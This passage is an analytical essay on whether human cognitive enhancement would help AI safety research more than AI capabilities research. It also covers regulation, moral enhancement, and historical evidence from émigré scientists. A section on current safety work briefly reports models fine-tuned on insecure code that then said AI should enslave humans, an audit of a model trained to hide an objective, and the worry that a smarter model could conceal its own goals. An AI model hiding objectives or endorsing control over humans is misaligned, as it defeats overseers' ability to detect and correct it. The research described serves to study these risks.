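In his 2013 notes, Muehlhauser raises the more extreme possibility that safe AI is so hard to build that it would take a large team of people with IQs above 200. People with IQs of 130 to 170 might still manage to build unsafe AI, given a few more decades, plenty of computing power and a lot of trial and error. An IQ of 200 would occur naturally about once in 76 billion people, so such a team could not exist without enhancement or something equivalent, such as digital copies of human brains. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets its target of seven standard deviations for a similar reason, as Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI raises philosophical problems that people now alive probably can't solve in the decades available.

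If there is a threshold like this, the size of the enhancement matters a lot. A pill that added 3 IQ points would bring nobody up to the threshold, so it would speed up capabilities research and do nothing for safety. Strong amplification could enable people to solve a safety problem that is currently beyond them.

Muehlhauser doubted the threshold was that high. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to make AI safe in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against the easier task of building unsafe AI. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill.

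He also considered a suggestion from Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on embryo selection, that enhancement would make AI development depend more on the designers' intelligence and understanding, and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge. According to Bostrom's article for The Conversation, this would be welcome because people with enough hardware could build a powerful AI without understanding it. Muehlhauser agreed with Shulman but doubted that the effect was large enough to change the outcome. Since then, companies have made most of their progress by training ever larger models whose workings they only partly understand, so enhancement would have to reverse a strong trend.

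Muehlhauser's main consideration was that powerful enhancement would spread widely and speed up science and economic growth in general. He leaned reluctantly towards the view that safe AI has a better chance in a world with slow economic growth.

### Narrow targets and first attempts

Benson-Tilsen's argument that higher intelligence favors safety starts from the idea that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is much easier than getting usable energy from it. Benson-Tilsen argues that an AI that causes havoc is likewise easier to build than one that benefits humanity, so the good outcome requires more ideas and therefore more brainpower.

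This shows that safety is the bigger job, but not that it would gain more from higher intelligence. If safety needed twice as many ideas as AGI and an enhancement made everyone produce ideas 25 per cent faster, both fields would speed up by the same factor. AGI is also a narrow target, since most possible programs aren't intelligent.

A better reason is that safety researchers may have only one attempt. Someone trying to build AGI can fail, see what went wrong and try again, because a failed attempt is harmless. Safety researchers may therefore have to work out from theory what capabilities researchers can learn by trial and error.

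Having only one attempt at making AGI safe makes ability more valuable to safety research, but it doesn't make ability less useful to capabilities research. Suppose each attempt at either building AGI or making it safe has a 10 per cent chance of success. Capabilities researchers can keep trying and will need ten attempts on average, while safety researchers will probably fail on their only attempt. If enhancement doubles the chance of success, the chance of a safe AGI rises to 20 per cent, but the expected number of attempts needed to build AGI falls from ten to five, so AGI might arrive in half the time.

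### Knowing when a solution is right

One reader of Muehlhauser's notes suggested asking how likely a team is to be right when it believes it has built a safe AI, rather than whether people of a given IQ could build one. A team that is right nine times in ten is far safer than one that is right half the time, even if both take equally long, so a speed-up factor doesn't measure this benefit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base much of their case for enhancement on this kind of accuracy. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that alignment is probably solvable, but that people aren't intelligent enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were reliably fooled about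 whether they could make gold. Scientists also often hold on to a theory until evidence has refuted it several times, which is usually tolerable because one scientist's mistake doesn't kill everyone.

Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from sparse evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, presents this as a hopeful strategy that is neither easy nor guaranteed. It is also a guess, since no such people have ever existed. Muehlhauser's doubt applies here too, because the ability to notice one's own mistakes may not keep rising with IQ.

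A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Yudkowsky as no longer believing that present civilisation would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it can't distinguish real alignment work from bogus work. Dai replied that, in that case, policymakers can't tell whether Yudkowsky is right. Enhanced researchers would face the same difficulty even if they had a correct solution, because they would have to persuade unenhanced officials and executives to choose it over a cheaper one that sounded just as good.

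### Enhancement after a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think enhanced researchers could win a race against the AI industry. Their plan needs many such people to work for years or decades, so they want governments to first shut down the companies developing the most capable AI systems. They reject pursuing enhancement while AI development continues. They think that even if AI helped biologists enhance people soon, those people would probably not solve alignment in time if the industry were six years from superintelligence.

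If a halt stopped capabilities research completely, any benefit to safety would be a net gain, and it wouldn't matter which field enhancement helped more. But a real halt would be less complete. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen expects exploratory research to escape a ban. By contributing to that research, enhanced people could shorten the halt they were supposed to use.

The *FAQ* also explains how a halt and enhancement work together. A halt only postpones the danger unless there is progress on a solution. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, bringing it forward by a year helps as much as making the halt last a year longer. Suppose a halt will hold for 30 years and enhanced people need 35 years from today to grow up and solve alignment. Governments could close the gap by extending the halt by five years, or biologists could do so by developing the technology five years sooner.

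The plan also assumes that enhanced people would want what other people want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this because such people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They recommend raising intelligence slowly, starting with visibly altruistic people, and acknowledge that worrying about a power grab is legitimate. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that people with IQs of perhaps 300 or more, effectively a successor species, would be harder to align than AI. The disagreement is partly about how far intelligence would be raised, since one or two steps beyond Einstein is far short of an IQ of 300.

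### Why safety might gain less

The most detailed case against these arguments comes from someone who works on enhancement. According to Mother Jones (2026), Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos. *HIA and X-risk part 2* nevertheless argues that capabilities research would make much better use of extra brainpower. (Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe every argument in the essay, but says that some of them give real pause.)

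Capabilities researchers get better feedback than safety researchers. They can always find the frontier of their field by looking for things that current systems do badly, and they can see whether a fix works. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems mostly appear only in actual AGIs, so today's experiments reveal little about them. Safety researchers may not even have the concepts to ask the right questions. Enhancement would also speed up neighbouring fields, where progress favours capabilities. Faster chips or a discovery about the brain are more likely to help someone build a mind of any sort than a safe one.

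Ideas in capabilities research also combine more readily than ideas in alignment. If a company has five training methods, five model designs and five datasets, it can try 125 combinations, and a sixth training method adds 25 more. Ideas in alignment are often constraints, which show why some type of solution can't work. A new constraint saves people from wasting time, but it doesn't add new combinations to try.

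For the same reason, alignment is harder to divide among many people. Benson-Tilsen compares it to P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that whole classes of proof can't settle the question, and anyone who doesn't know these results will probably waste years on an approach that can't work. Alignment researchers may similarly have to learn most of the known constraints before they can contribute. Benson-Tilsen isn't sure the comparison is accurate, but if it is, additional researchers would often duplicate one another's work.

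This is a good argument that more people would help alignment less than capabilities, but a poor one about more able people, because ability matters more when work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a solution requires ten insights, each of which depends on the one before and takes a good researcher four years. A second researcher may not shorten the 40 years at all, but one who needs only three years per insight would shorten them to 30.

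Benson-Tilsen's remaining objection is that alignment relies more on traits that IQ tests measure poorly, such as patience, humility about one's own ideas, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, and the willingness to drop an interesting problem that doesn't matter. If half of a researcher's job depends on such traits, an enhancement that doubles the speed of the other half makes the whole job only 1.33 times as fast.

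Both sides of the debate appeal to the shortage of feedback. Bostrom argues that it leaves safety researchers with little except thinking to rely on, so thinking has a high weight. Benson-Tilsen argues that it causes much of their thinking to lead nowhere, so a gain in IQ adds less to their output. Both could be right, because Bostrom's point implies a higher s for safety research in the speed-up formula, while Benson-Tilsen's implies a lower b.

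Suppose everyone in both fields uses an enhancer that raises capabilities researchers' output by 10 per cent. With weights of 0.5 for capabilities and 0.9 for safety, safety research speeds up more if the enhancer raises safety researchers' output by more than 5.4 per cent. The obstacles that Benson-Tilsen describes would have to cancel nearly half the benefit to safety researchers before capabilities gained more. That is possible, but it is a hard condition to meet if the weight of 0.9 is right.

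### A few exceptional people or many able ones

Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment would benefit most from having more extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research would also benefit from having many more people who are only fairly intelligent. A company can employ thousands of good engineers to test variations of a method that works, but it is less clear how they would help with a problem that nobody has yet formulated properly.

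Whether enhancement favours safety would then depend on which group grows more. The table shows how many fairly able people and how many exceptional people there would be in a population of one million, using IQs above 130 and above 160 as illustrative cutoffs and assuming that IQ follows a bell curve even at the extremes.

| Change | IQ above 130 | IQ above 160 |
|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 22,750 | 32 |
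| Everyone gains 5 points | 47,790 | 123 |
| One person in 100 gains 30 points | 27,520 | 259 |
| 10,000 average people rise to just above 130 | 32,750 | 32 |

A gain of 5 points for everyone roughly doubles the number of fairly able people but nearly quadruples the number of exceptional ones. Strong amplification for one person in 100 adds only about a fifth to the fairly able group but makes the exceptional group eight times as large. If Benson-Tilsen is right about what each field needs, both changes should favour safety proportionally, even though they create far more fairly able people than exceptional ones.

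The last row represents a method that helps average people but not the most able. Such a method would give capabilities research many more recruits but wouldn't produce the people safety research most needs. Stimulants may work like this, if modafinil helps low performers more than high performers. Embryo selection probably wouldn't, because it would shift the whole range of ability among the children.

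These figures also weaken the objection about other traits. Suppose good alignment research takes both an IQ above 160 and unusually good judgement, and that one person in 100 has such judgement, regardless of IQ. In a population of 100 million, only 32 people would have both. If one person in 100 gained 30 IQ points, 259 would. Requiring judgement makes suitable people much rarer, but their number still grows eightfold. The *FAQ* uses the same idea to argue that enhancement should be available at scale, because even if nobody can raise wisdom directly, some of the many people with enhanced intelligence will have it by chance. This doesn't help an existing researcher who takes a pill and lacks judgement, so the objection is stronger against drugs than against embryo selection.

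The thresholds of 130 and 160 are arbitrary, and IQ tests are unreliable at such high scores. It is also unclear how much more a person with an IQ of 160 would contribute to alignment than a person with an IQ of 145.

### How safety researchers work today

Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen both describe safety research as a field with little to experiment on, but in 2025 and 2026 much of it has consisted of experiments on language models. Researchers train a model to misbehave and check whether their methods detect it, test whether one AI system can monitor another, or examine the patterns inside a network for clues to what it is computing.

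Some of these experiments have given the kind of feedback that Benson-Tilsen finds lacking. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then sometimes produced harmful advice, or statements that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. Theory had not led researchers to expect this. Other groups soon reproduced the effect in different models and looked for its cause inside the networks, so one finding quickly led to several more, which is how Benson-Tilsen describes progress in capabilities.

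Safety experiments also require things that intelligence can't supply, such as access to a model's internal workings and training data. In March 2025, Anthropic described an exercise in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could send the model messages but lacked that access, failed. Smarter people on the fourth team might have thought of better questions, but access would have been more likely to help.

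Most researchers outside the leading companies are in a similar position to the fourth team, at least when they study the most capable models. They can use models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a network behaves), but these models lag behind the best private ones. Safety teams inside the companies have better access but still need computing power that their employers could use for products or training.

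A weight of 0.9 is therefore probably too high for experimental safety research. If the true figure is 0.6, the enhancer in the earlier example has to raise safety researchers' output by 8.3 per cent, not 5.4, to match a 10 per cent gain in capabilities. Benson-Tilsen's obstacles would then have to cancel only about a sixth of the benefit to safety researchers for the two fields to speed up equally. But those obstacles are also smaller when people can run experiments, combine the results and divide the work. Experimental safety research resembles capabilities research in both its weight and its obstacles, so enhancement might well speed up the two fields by similar amounts.

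Experiments could also bring back Bostrom's burning-fuse problem. Suppose companies release a new generation of models every 12 months, and safety researchers need nine months to study each one. If enhancement makes capabilities research 1.5 times as fast, a new generation arrives every eight months, and safety researchers have to work at least 1.125 times as fast to finish before the next one arrives. Some of that work is watching how people use a model and how it fails, which higher intelligence may not speed up much.

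The main objection is that today's experiments may study the wrong systems. A model trained to hide an objective differs from one that hides an objective of its own and is smarter than the people examining it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers have no reliable way to check a proposed solution for superintelligence. Running many experiments doesn't guarantee success, as alchemy showed. If alignment is hard in the way Yudkowsky and Soares believe, current practice shows what limits safety research today but not what will limit the work needed to align superintelligence.

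### What each side has to assume

The view that safety gains more depends on the decisive problems being theoretical, so that experiments can't replace insight, and on capabilities research remaining limited by computing power. Higher IQ must also improve judgement, or at least produce enough clever people that some of them have good judgement. The enhancement must also arrive in time. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on a halt to AI development first, so it gives little reason to expect a benefit from enhancement while companies are still racing.

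The opposing case also depends on alignment being theoretical, because otherwise feedback wouldn't be so scarce. It also depends on extra intelligence mostly failing to produce progress on theoretical problems. That is easy to believe of a few extra IQ points but harder to believe of 50, unless alignment relies on abilities that barely rise with IQ. For strong amplification, the case holds only if, in addition, either the gains go mainly to people who end up fairly able but not exceptional, or capabilities researchers can use their gains to make progress without waiting for more computing power.

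Someone who expects ordinary experimental work to keep AI safe has less reason to think that safety research would gain either more or less from higher intelligence than AI development would. On that view, safety researchers need access to each generation of models and enough time and computing power to study it. Higher intelligence would help them, but probably about as much as it would help the people building the next generation.

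## Effects on regulation, public judgement and values

Whether AI turns out well depends on more people than researchers. Governments have to write and enforce rules, voters have to care whether they do, and a few people may want to use new technology to hurt others. Enhancement could make all of these people more intelligent too.

### Faster science and the power to do harm

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known argument that cognitive enhancement is dangerous in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). They argue that doing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Scientific progress allows ever smaller groups, and eventually single people, to kill millions, for example with biological weapons, and among billions of people somebody will want to. Moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that make people more altruistic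 and just, could reduce this danger, but it would have to reach almost everyone, and nobody yet knows how to do it. Until somebody does, they consider scientific progress "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger by speeding up that progress.

The argument depends on how many people have the means to do harm. Suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon that could end civilisation. The chance that at least one person would use it is 0.01 per cent if 1,000 people can make it, and 63 per cent if ten million can. Cognitive enhancement could increase the number of capable people directly, or lead to discoveries that make the weapon easier to build. Moral enhancement that halved the share of dangerous people would reduce the 63 per cent only to 39 per cent. Persson and Savulescu were thinking of nuclear and biological weapons, but an AI system that anyone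 could use to design a pathogen would raise the same problem.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, disputes the claim that doing harm is easier than doing good. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman killed 32 people in a few minutes at Virginia Tech in 2007, and that people can almost never save 32 lives so quickly. Harris replies that in 2009 a passenger overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people, and that a vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox. These examples show that people can do a great deal of good, sometimes quickly, but not that it is as easy as doing harm. The passenger could save 290 lives only because the bomber had put them in danger. Defenders also have to be ready everywhere, because an attacker can choose the time and place.

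Harris also objects that malice is only part of the danger, quoting the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that someone "merely incompetent" could cause a disaster. Persson and Savulescu agree in their reply, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, but say they claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary, not sufficient. Harris's point matters more for AI than for weapons, because few people in the field want a catastrophe, and a kind engineer can still misjudge whether a system is safe. Cognitive enhancement might help if it improved judgement. Moral enhancement could help too, since a more altruistic engineer might be more willing to give up a high salary or a lead over a rival.

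The two sides disagree about how much cognitive enhancement would improve people's morals. Harris thinks moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, because prejudices such as racism usually rest on false beliefs that education and clear thinking can correct. Persson and Savulescu reply that a good person must know what is right and also want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness. Someone who believes that advanced AI is dangerous and still takes a job building it may lack that motivation.

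Harris takes Persson and Savulescu to want cognitive enhancement paused, and objects that people would die waiting for treatments that faster science could have produced. Persson and Savulescu deny this. They called scientific progress worse in one respect, not overall. In a later paper, they speculated that technological development became worse overall about half a century ago, when it first gave people the means to destroy everything, and that it will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. They still don't recommend a halt, because they think moral enhancement itself requires more science.

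Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, presents that last point as a dilemma for them, since the research they fear is also the research they need. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that the proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement. Fenton also criticises their comparison of scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well. It could be very large for people suffering from disease or crop failure, and enhanced scientists might prevent a catastrophe, for instance by finding a way to reverse climate change.

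Persson and Savulescu later answered that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. But the same weight must apply to the catastrophes that enhancement would prevent, so we still need to know which risks enhancement would increase, which it would reduce, and by how much.

The science writer Ronald Bailey cites three historical trends as evidence in *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, on the Oxford Martin School's website. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002. England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to 0.6, and the number of international wars in a typical year fell from six in the 1950s to less than one. These trends show that a society can become more intelligent and less violent at the same time, but not that one change caused the other. Much of the fall in murder came centuries before anyone measured IQ. Averages are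 also weak evidence about the chance that one person will kill millions, which is what Persson and Savulescu fear.

### The reversal test

Some opponents of enhancement may simply prefer the world as it is. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call such a preference status quo bias when it is irrational. They cite a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Most customers in both groups preferred the service they already had (60.2 per cent of those with the reliable supply and 58.3 per cent of those without it). Only 5.7 per cent of the first group wanted the cheaper, less reliable service, and only 5.8 per cent of the second wanted to pay more for the better one.

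Bostrom and Ord check for this bias by asking people who think that raising intelligence would have bad consequences whether lowering it would be bad too. Anyone who says yes is claiming that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. That would be a coincidence, because most possible levels aren't better than those on either side. The person therefore needs to explain why the present level is an exception. If they can't, we should suspect bias.

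tsvibt applies the test to existential risk. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and the present level is unlikely to be the safest one, so raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk. Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't really a proof.

The first step assumes too much. Someone who thinks intelligence helps capabilities research more than safety research can consistently say that slightly lower intelligence would make AI less dangerous. In the speed-up formula, the field that gains more from a small rise in thinking also loses more from a small fall. They aren't claiming that the present level is best, so the test doesn't apply to them. Their answer sounds perverse mainly because lower intelligence would do harm in other ways, such as delaying cures for diseases. Bostrom and Ord accept that critics can pass the test in this way. They suggest that the philosopher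 Michael Sandel may do so, because he opposes giving parents more influence over their children's traits and seems to think they already have too much.

Bostrom and Ord also consider several defences for people who think that raising and lowering intelligence would both be bad. One is that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. They reply that it did so for conditions that have changed. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but most people now have plenty of food and doctors can perform caesareans. Another defence is that the consequences are too uncertain. They answer that the consequences could also be unexpectedly good, and that more intelligent people might foresee threats that nobody yet understands. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that they missed another way of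 meeting the challenge and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* probably contains the strongest defence of the AI case. Society's institutions have some ability to restrain dangerous technologies, which they developed among people with roughly today's intelligence. A rapid rise or fall in intelligence could disrupt these institutions, so the present level might be safer than a higher or lower one, at least for a while.

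Bostrom and Ord discuss transition costs of this kind. For example, the United States may be right not to adopt the metric system, even though it is better, because switching would be so expensive. They reply that the transition costs of enhancement would come only once, while the benefits would be permanent. This is a good answer if the cost is rewriting school curricula, but not if AGI could escape human control during the ten years that regulators needed to catch up, because there might be nobody left to enjoy the benefits.

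Bostrom and Ord have a second test, meant to account for transition costs. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and people take a permanent enhancement that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the enhancement would have been good even without the poison. But people in this story recover gradually, so the test is little help in judging a sudden rise in intelligence. They also acknowledge that their original test is less conclusive for very large changes.

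The speed of the change is therefore crucial. The American gain that Bailey cites was about 3 points a decade, and institutions survived it. If one couple in ten used embryo selection and their children gained 5 points, the average for children born in those years would rise by only half a point. Regulators could easily adapt to that. They might struggle much more if strong amplification produced a few hundred exceptional AI researchers, because those people could transform the technology while average intelligence hardly changed.

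### Whether regulators could keep up

Regulating AI usually takes fewer new ideas than developing it. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, people already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it takes a lot of work. Officials then need time to understand the danger, come to terms with it and negotiate with one another, often while other crises distract them. Most of the people involved are already alive and would get little or no benefit from genetic enhancement. Enhancement might also strengthen AI companies' lobbyists by making the industry richer.

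Values may change slowly for similar reasons. A researcher who comes to believe that her work is dangerous still has to decide what to do about her career, her colleagues and her income. Someone trying to persuade her to leave may need empathy and patience more than a high IQ. Society also offers few rewards for work whose benefits come only in the long term and go mostly to other people, so more intelligent people might put their extra ability into work that rewards them sooner.

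Benson-Tilsen warns that a small advantage for researchers could have a large effect if regulators were only just keeping up. Suppose companies produce 90 new systems a year and a regulator can examine 100. If enhancement raises the companies' output by 25 per cent and the regulator's capacity by 5 per cent, the companies will produce 112 or 113 systems a year and the regulator will be able to examine 105, leaving seven or eight unexamined. If the regulator could examine only 10 per cent of the systems to begin with, the same changes would reduce its coverage only to 8.4 per cent.

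Enhancement could also cause political conflicts that weaken regulation. Countries quarrelling over who may enhance their citizens would find it harder to agree on an AI treaty. Unenhanced people might feel they no longer had any say in the future and stop trying to influence it. Enhanced people might become more capable without becoming wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

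In the earlier essay in favour of enhancement, Benson-Tilsen argues that a more able society would be better at overseeing AI. It would be richer, so it could afford more inspectors and put more energy into working out treaties. It would also have less reason to gamble on AGI, because millions of brilliant people would already be curing cancer and inventing new sources of energy. And since most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, making enhancement available to everyone would strengthen the majority's ability to restrain a reckless minority. Bostrom and Ord also suggest that if people could learn complicated rules more easily, lawmakers could write laws that served their purposes better.

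The argument from wealth is the weakest of these. A rich society can pay for data centres as well as inspectors, and even if cancer were cured, companies would still have reasons to build AGI, such as profit and fear of their competitors. The argument about the majority is more persuasive, but it requires enhancement to reach voters and officials at about the same time as researchers. A drug could do that, though the effect of present drugs would be tiny. Embryo selection would reach researchers well before officials, because senior politicians are usually much older than people starting research. The first enhanced people might work in laboratories for 25 years before many of their generation held high office.

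### Whether more intelligent people are more patient and cooperative

To regulate AI well, people have to make sacrifices now for safety later, and keep agreements they could gain from breaking. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people with higher test scores are better at this.

*Delay Discounting and Intelligence* (2008), by Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray, combined 24 studies of patience, measured by how strongly people preferred a small reward soon to a larger one later. This preference had a correlation of −0.23 with intelligence, so more intelligent people were somewhat more patient, but intelligence accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation. If the relationship were entirely causal, a gain of 5 IQ points would make someone 0.08 standard deviations more patient, and a gain of 30 points would make them 0.46 more patient. The true effects are probably smaller,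 partly because intelligent people tend to have higher incomes, and it is easier to wait for money if you don't need it today.

Much of the research on cooperation uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. In *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), the economist Garett Jones compared repeated versions of the game at different American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. But universities with high scores differ from others in many ways, including their students' wealth.

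Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos avoided part of this problem in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019) by grouping people by test score and having the higher and lower groups play separately. The higher-scoring groups cooperated much more in the long run, especially in games where cooperating meant giving up an immediate gain for a later one. This is better evidence, although nobody's intelligence changed during the experiment.

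These results may not apply to a race to build AGI. Players in a repeated game cooperate partly because a betrayed partner can punish them in the next round. A company that built AGI first might never have to deal with its rivals again. Better cooperation could also make regulation harder if it helped companies lobby together against a law.

The evidence on group decisions is contradictory. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. A group's overall performance correlated only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence, and 0.26 with their skill at reading other people's emotions. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people for *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017) and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences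 between groups. If Bates and Gupta are right, enhancing the members of a committee would improve its decisions a great deal, but if Woolley and colleagues are right, it might be better to choose members who listen to one another.

Higher ability may help least when a question has become political. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of results. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin cream. When the same numbers were about gun control, they disagreed along party lines more than others did, apparently because they used their skill mainly when the obvious reading didn't suit them. A replication published in 2021 did not find that this bias increased with numerical ability, so the result is uncertain. If the original finding is right, enhancement wouldn't necessarily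 help voters agree about AI once the parties had taken sides.

### Economic growth and the risk from AI

Enhancement that reached a large part of the population would probably make the economy grow faster. Garett Jones and Joel Schneider estimated in *Intelligence, Human Capital, and Economic Growth* (2006) that each additional point of a country's average IQ was associated with 0.11 percentage points more growth a year. The data on national IQs are poor, and part of the association may exist because wealth raises test scores. If the estimate is right and higher IQ causes the extra growth, a gain of 5 points would raise growth from 2 per cent a year to 2.55 per cent. Income per person would then grow as much in just under 20 years as it otherwise would in 25.

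Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with Slower Economic Growth Have a Better Chance at FAI?* (2013) argues that faster growth is probably bad for AI safety. (FAI, or "friendly AI", is his term for AI that is safe and beneficial.) Like Benson-Tilsen, he thinks building safe AI takes a long series of insights that is hard to divide among many people, while work on unsafe AI is easier to divide and gains more from cheap computing power. A richer world can hire more researchers and buy more computers, which helps the builders of unsafe AI most. Muehlhauser's doubts about enhancement rest largely on this argument.

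In *Economic Growth and Parallelization of Work* (2014), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, accepts Yudkowsky's premise about sequential work but draws the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows because each person gets more done, a single researcher can complete more of the steps in a series before retiring and handing the work to someone who must first learn it.

Suppose a problem takes 45 years of work and a career lasts 30. A second researcher has to take over and spends 5 years catching up, so the solution takes 50 years. If researchers become 1.5 times as productive, one person can finish in 30 years. The work goes 1.67 times as fast, rather than 1.5, because no second researcher has to catch up.

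Grace's argument fits enhancement better than it fits economic growth in general, because enhancement makes individuals think faster. An economy can also grow by adding people or machines, which doesn't have that effect. But the argument doesn't account for Yudkowsky's point about computing power. If enhancement made the world richer and companies spent some of the money on chips, capabilities research would get an extra boost that the speed-up formula leaves out.

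Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014) that speeding up general progress has little effect on the very long run, because most advances would happen eventually anyway. On this view, growth affects the risk from AI mostly by speeding up some kinds of progress more than others, and work aimed directly at safety matters far more than the overall pace.

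The timing also makes growth a minor consideration for most forms of enhancement. Current drugs are too weak to change the growth rate noticeably. Embryo selection would affect growth only once selected children made up a large share of the workforce, which could not happen before the second half of this century even if most parents began using it now.

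## What past arrivals of talent and today's AI assistants show

Nobody has yet seen an enhancer change the speed of a whole field. The closest available evidence comes from times when a field suddenly gained very able people, and from the recent spread of AI assistants. Neither matches enhancement closely, because an enhancer makes someone already in the field more able, whereas a migrant scientist adds a person and an AI assistant does part of the work itself. But both can show whether extra ability increases what a field produces or mainly changes who produces it.

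### Émigré chemists and American patents

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and did the same in Austria after the 1938 annexation. Of the 535 academic chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) uses patents to measure how American chemistry changed after they arrived.

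Moser and colleagues examined 166 patent classes in which German and Austrian chemists had been active. The émigrés held patents in 60 of these. In those 60, patents by American inventors rose from 149 per class a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards. In the other 106, they rose only from 218 to 249. After adjusting for other influences, such as the age of each class, Moser and colleagues attribute at least 75 extra patents per class a year to the émigrés, an increase of 31 per cent, excluding the émigrés' own patents.

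The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To rule this out, the study also estimated the effect using the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, since they can't have chosen those with later American growth in mind. This raised the estimated increase to 71 per cent, possibly because antisemitism kept many émigrés out of the most promising fields, so the simpler comparison understated their effect.

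The extra patents came from newcomers, as established inventors patented no more in the émigrés' fields than elsewhere. About 35 per cent more inventors entered each of the émigrés' patent classes, and three-quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The effect built up slowly and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

The size of the estimate is hard to take literally. Seventy-five extra patents in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 for every émigré professor. Some of this is double counting, because many patents belong to more than one class. The professors were also part of a larger migration, which included at least 34 younger chemists. The yearly estimates become much less certain when Moser and colleagues allow each class to continue its earlier trend.

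Displacement is also hard to rule out, because the newcomers to these 166 classes might otherwise have invented things in fields the study didn't cover. Still, patenting rose in both groups of classes, so the growth in the émigrés' fields didn't come from a decline in the rest of chemistry.

### Soviet mathematicians and American papers

The Soviet Union kept its mathematicians apart from the West for decades. The authorities read the letters they sent abroad and required them to get permission to publish in foreign journals. Soviet and American mathematicians therefore specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, 336 to the United States. They each published about 20 more papers between 1992 and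 2008 than the average American mathematician.

Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), sorted American mathematicians by how closely their earlier work overlapped with Soviet research. They then used each person's record up to 1991 to predict how many papers they would publish from 1992 to 1999.

| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
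|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (a quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (a quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The Americans who competed most directly with the émigrés published over 1,000 fewer papers a year than predicted. They also wrote fewer highly cited papers, and many moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The total number of papers, including the émigrés', was slightly below the prediction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The émigrés' work seems to have displaced other people's and added little to the total.

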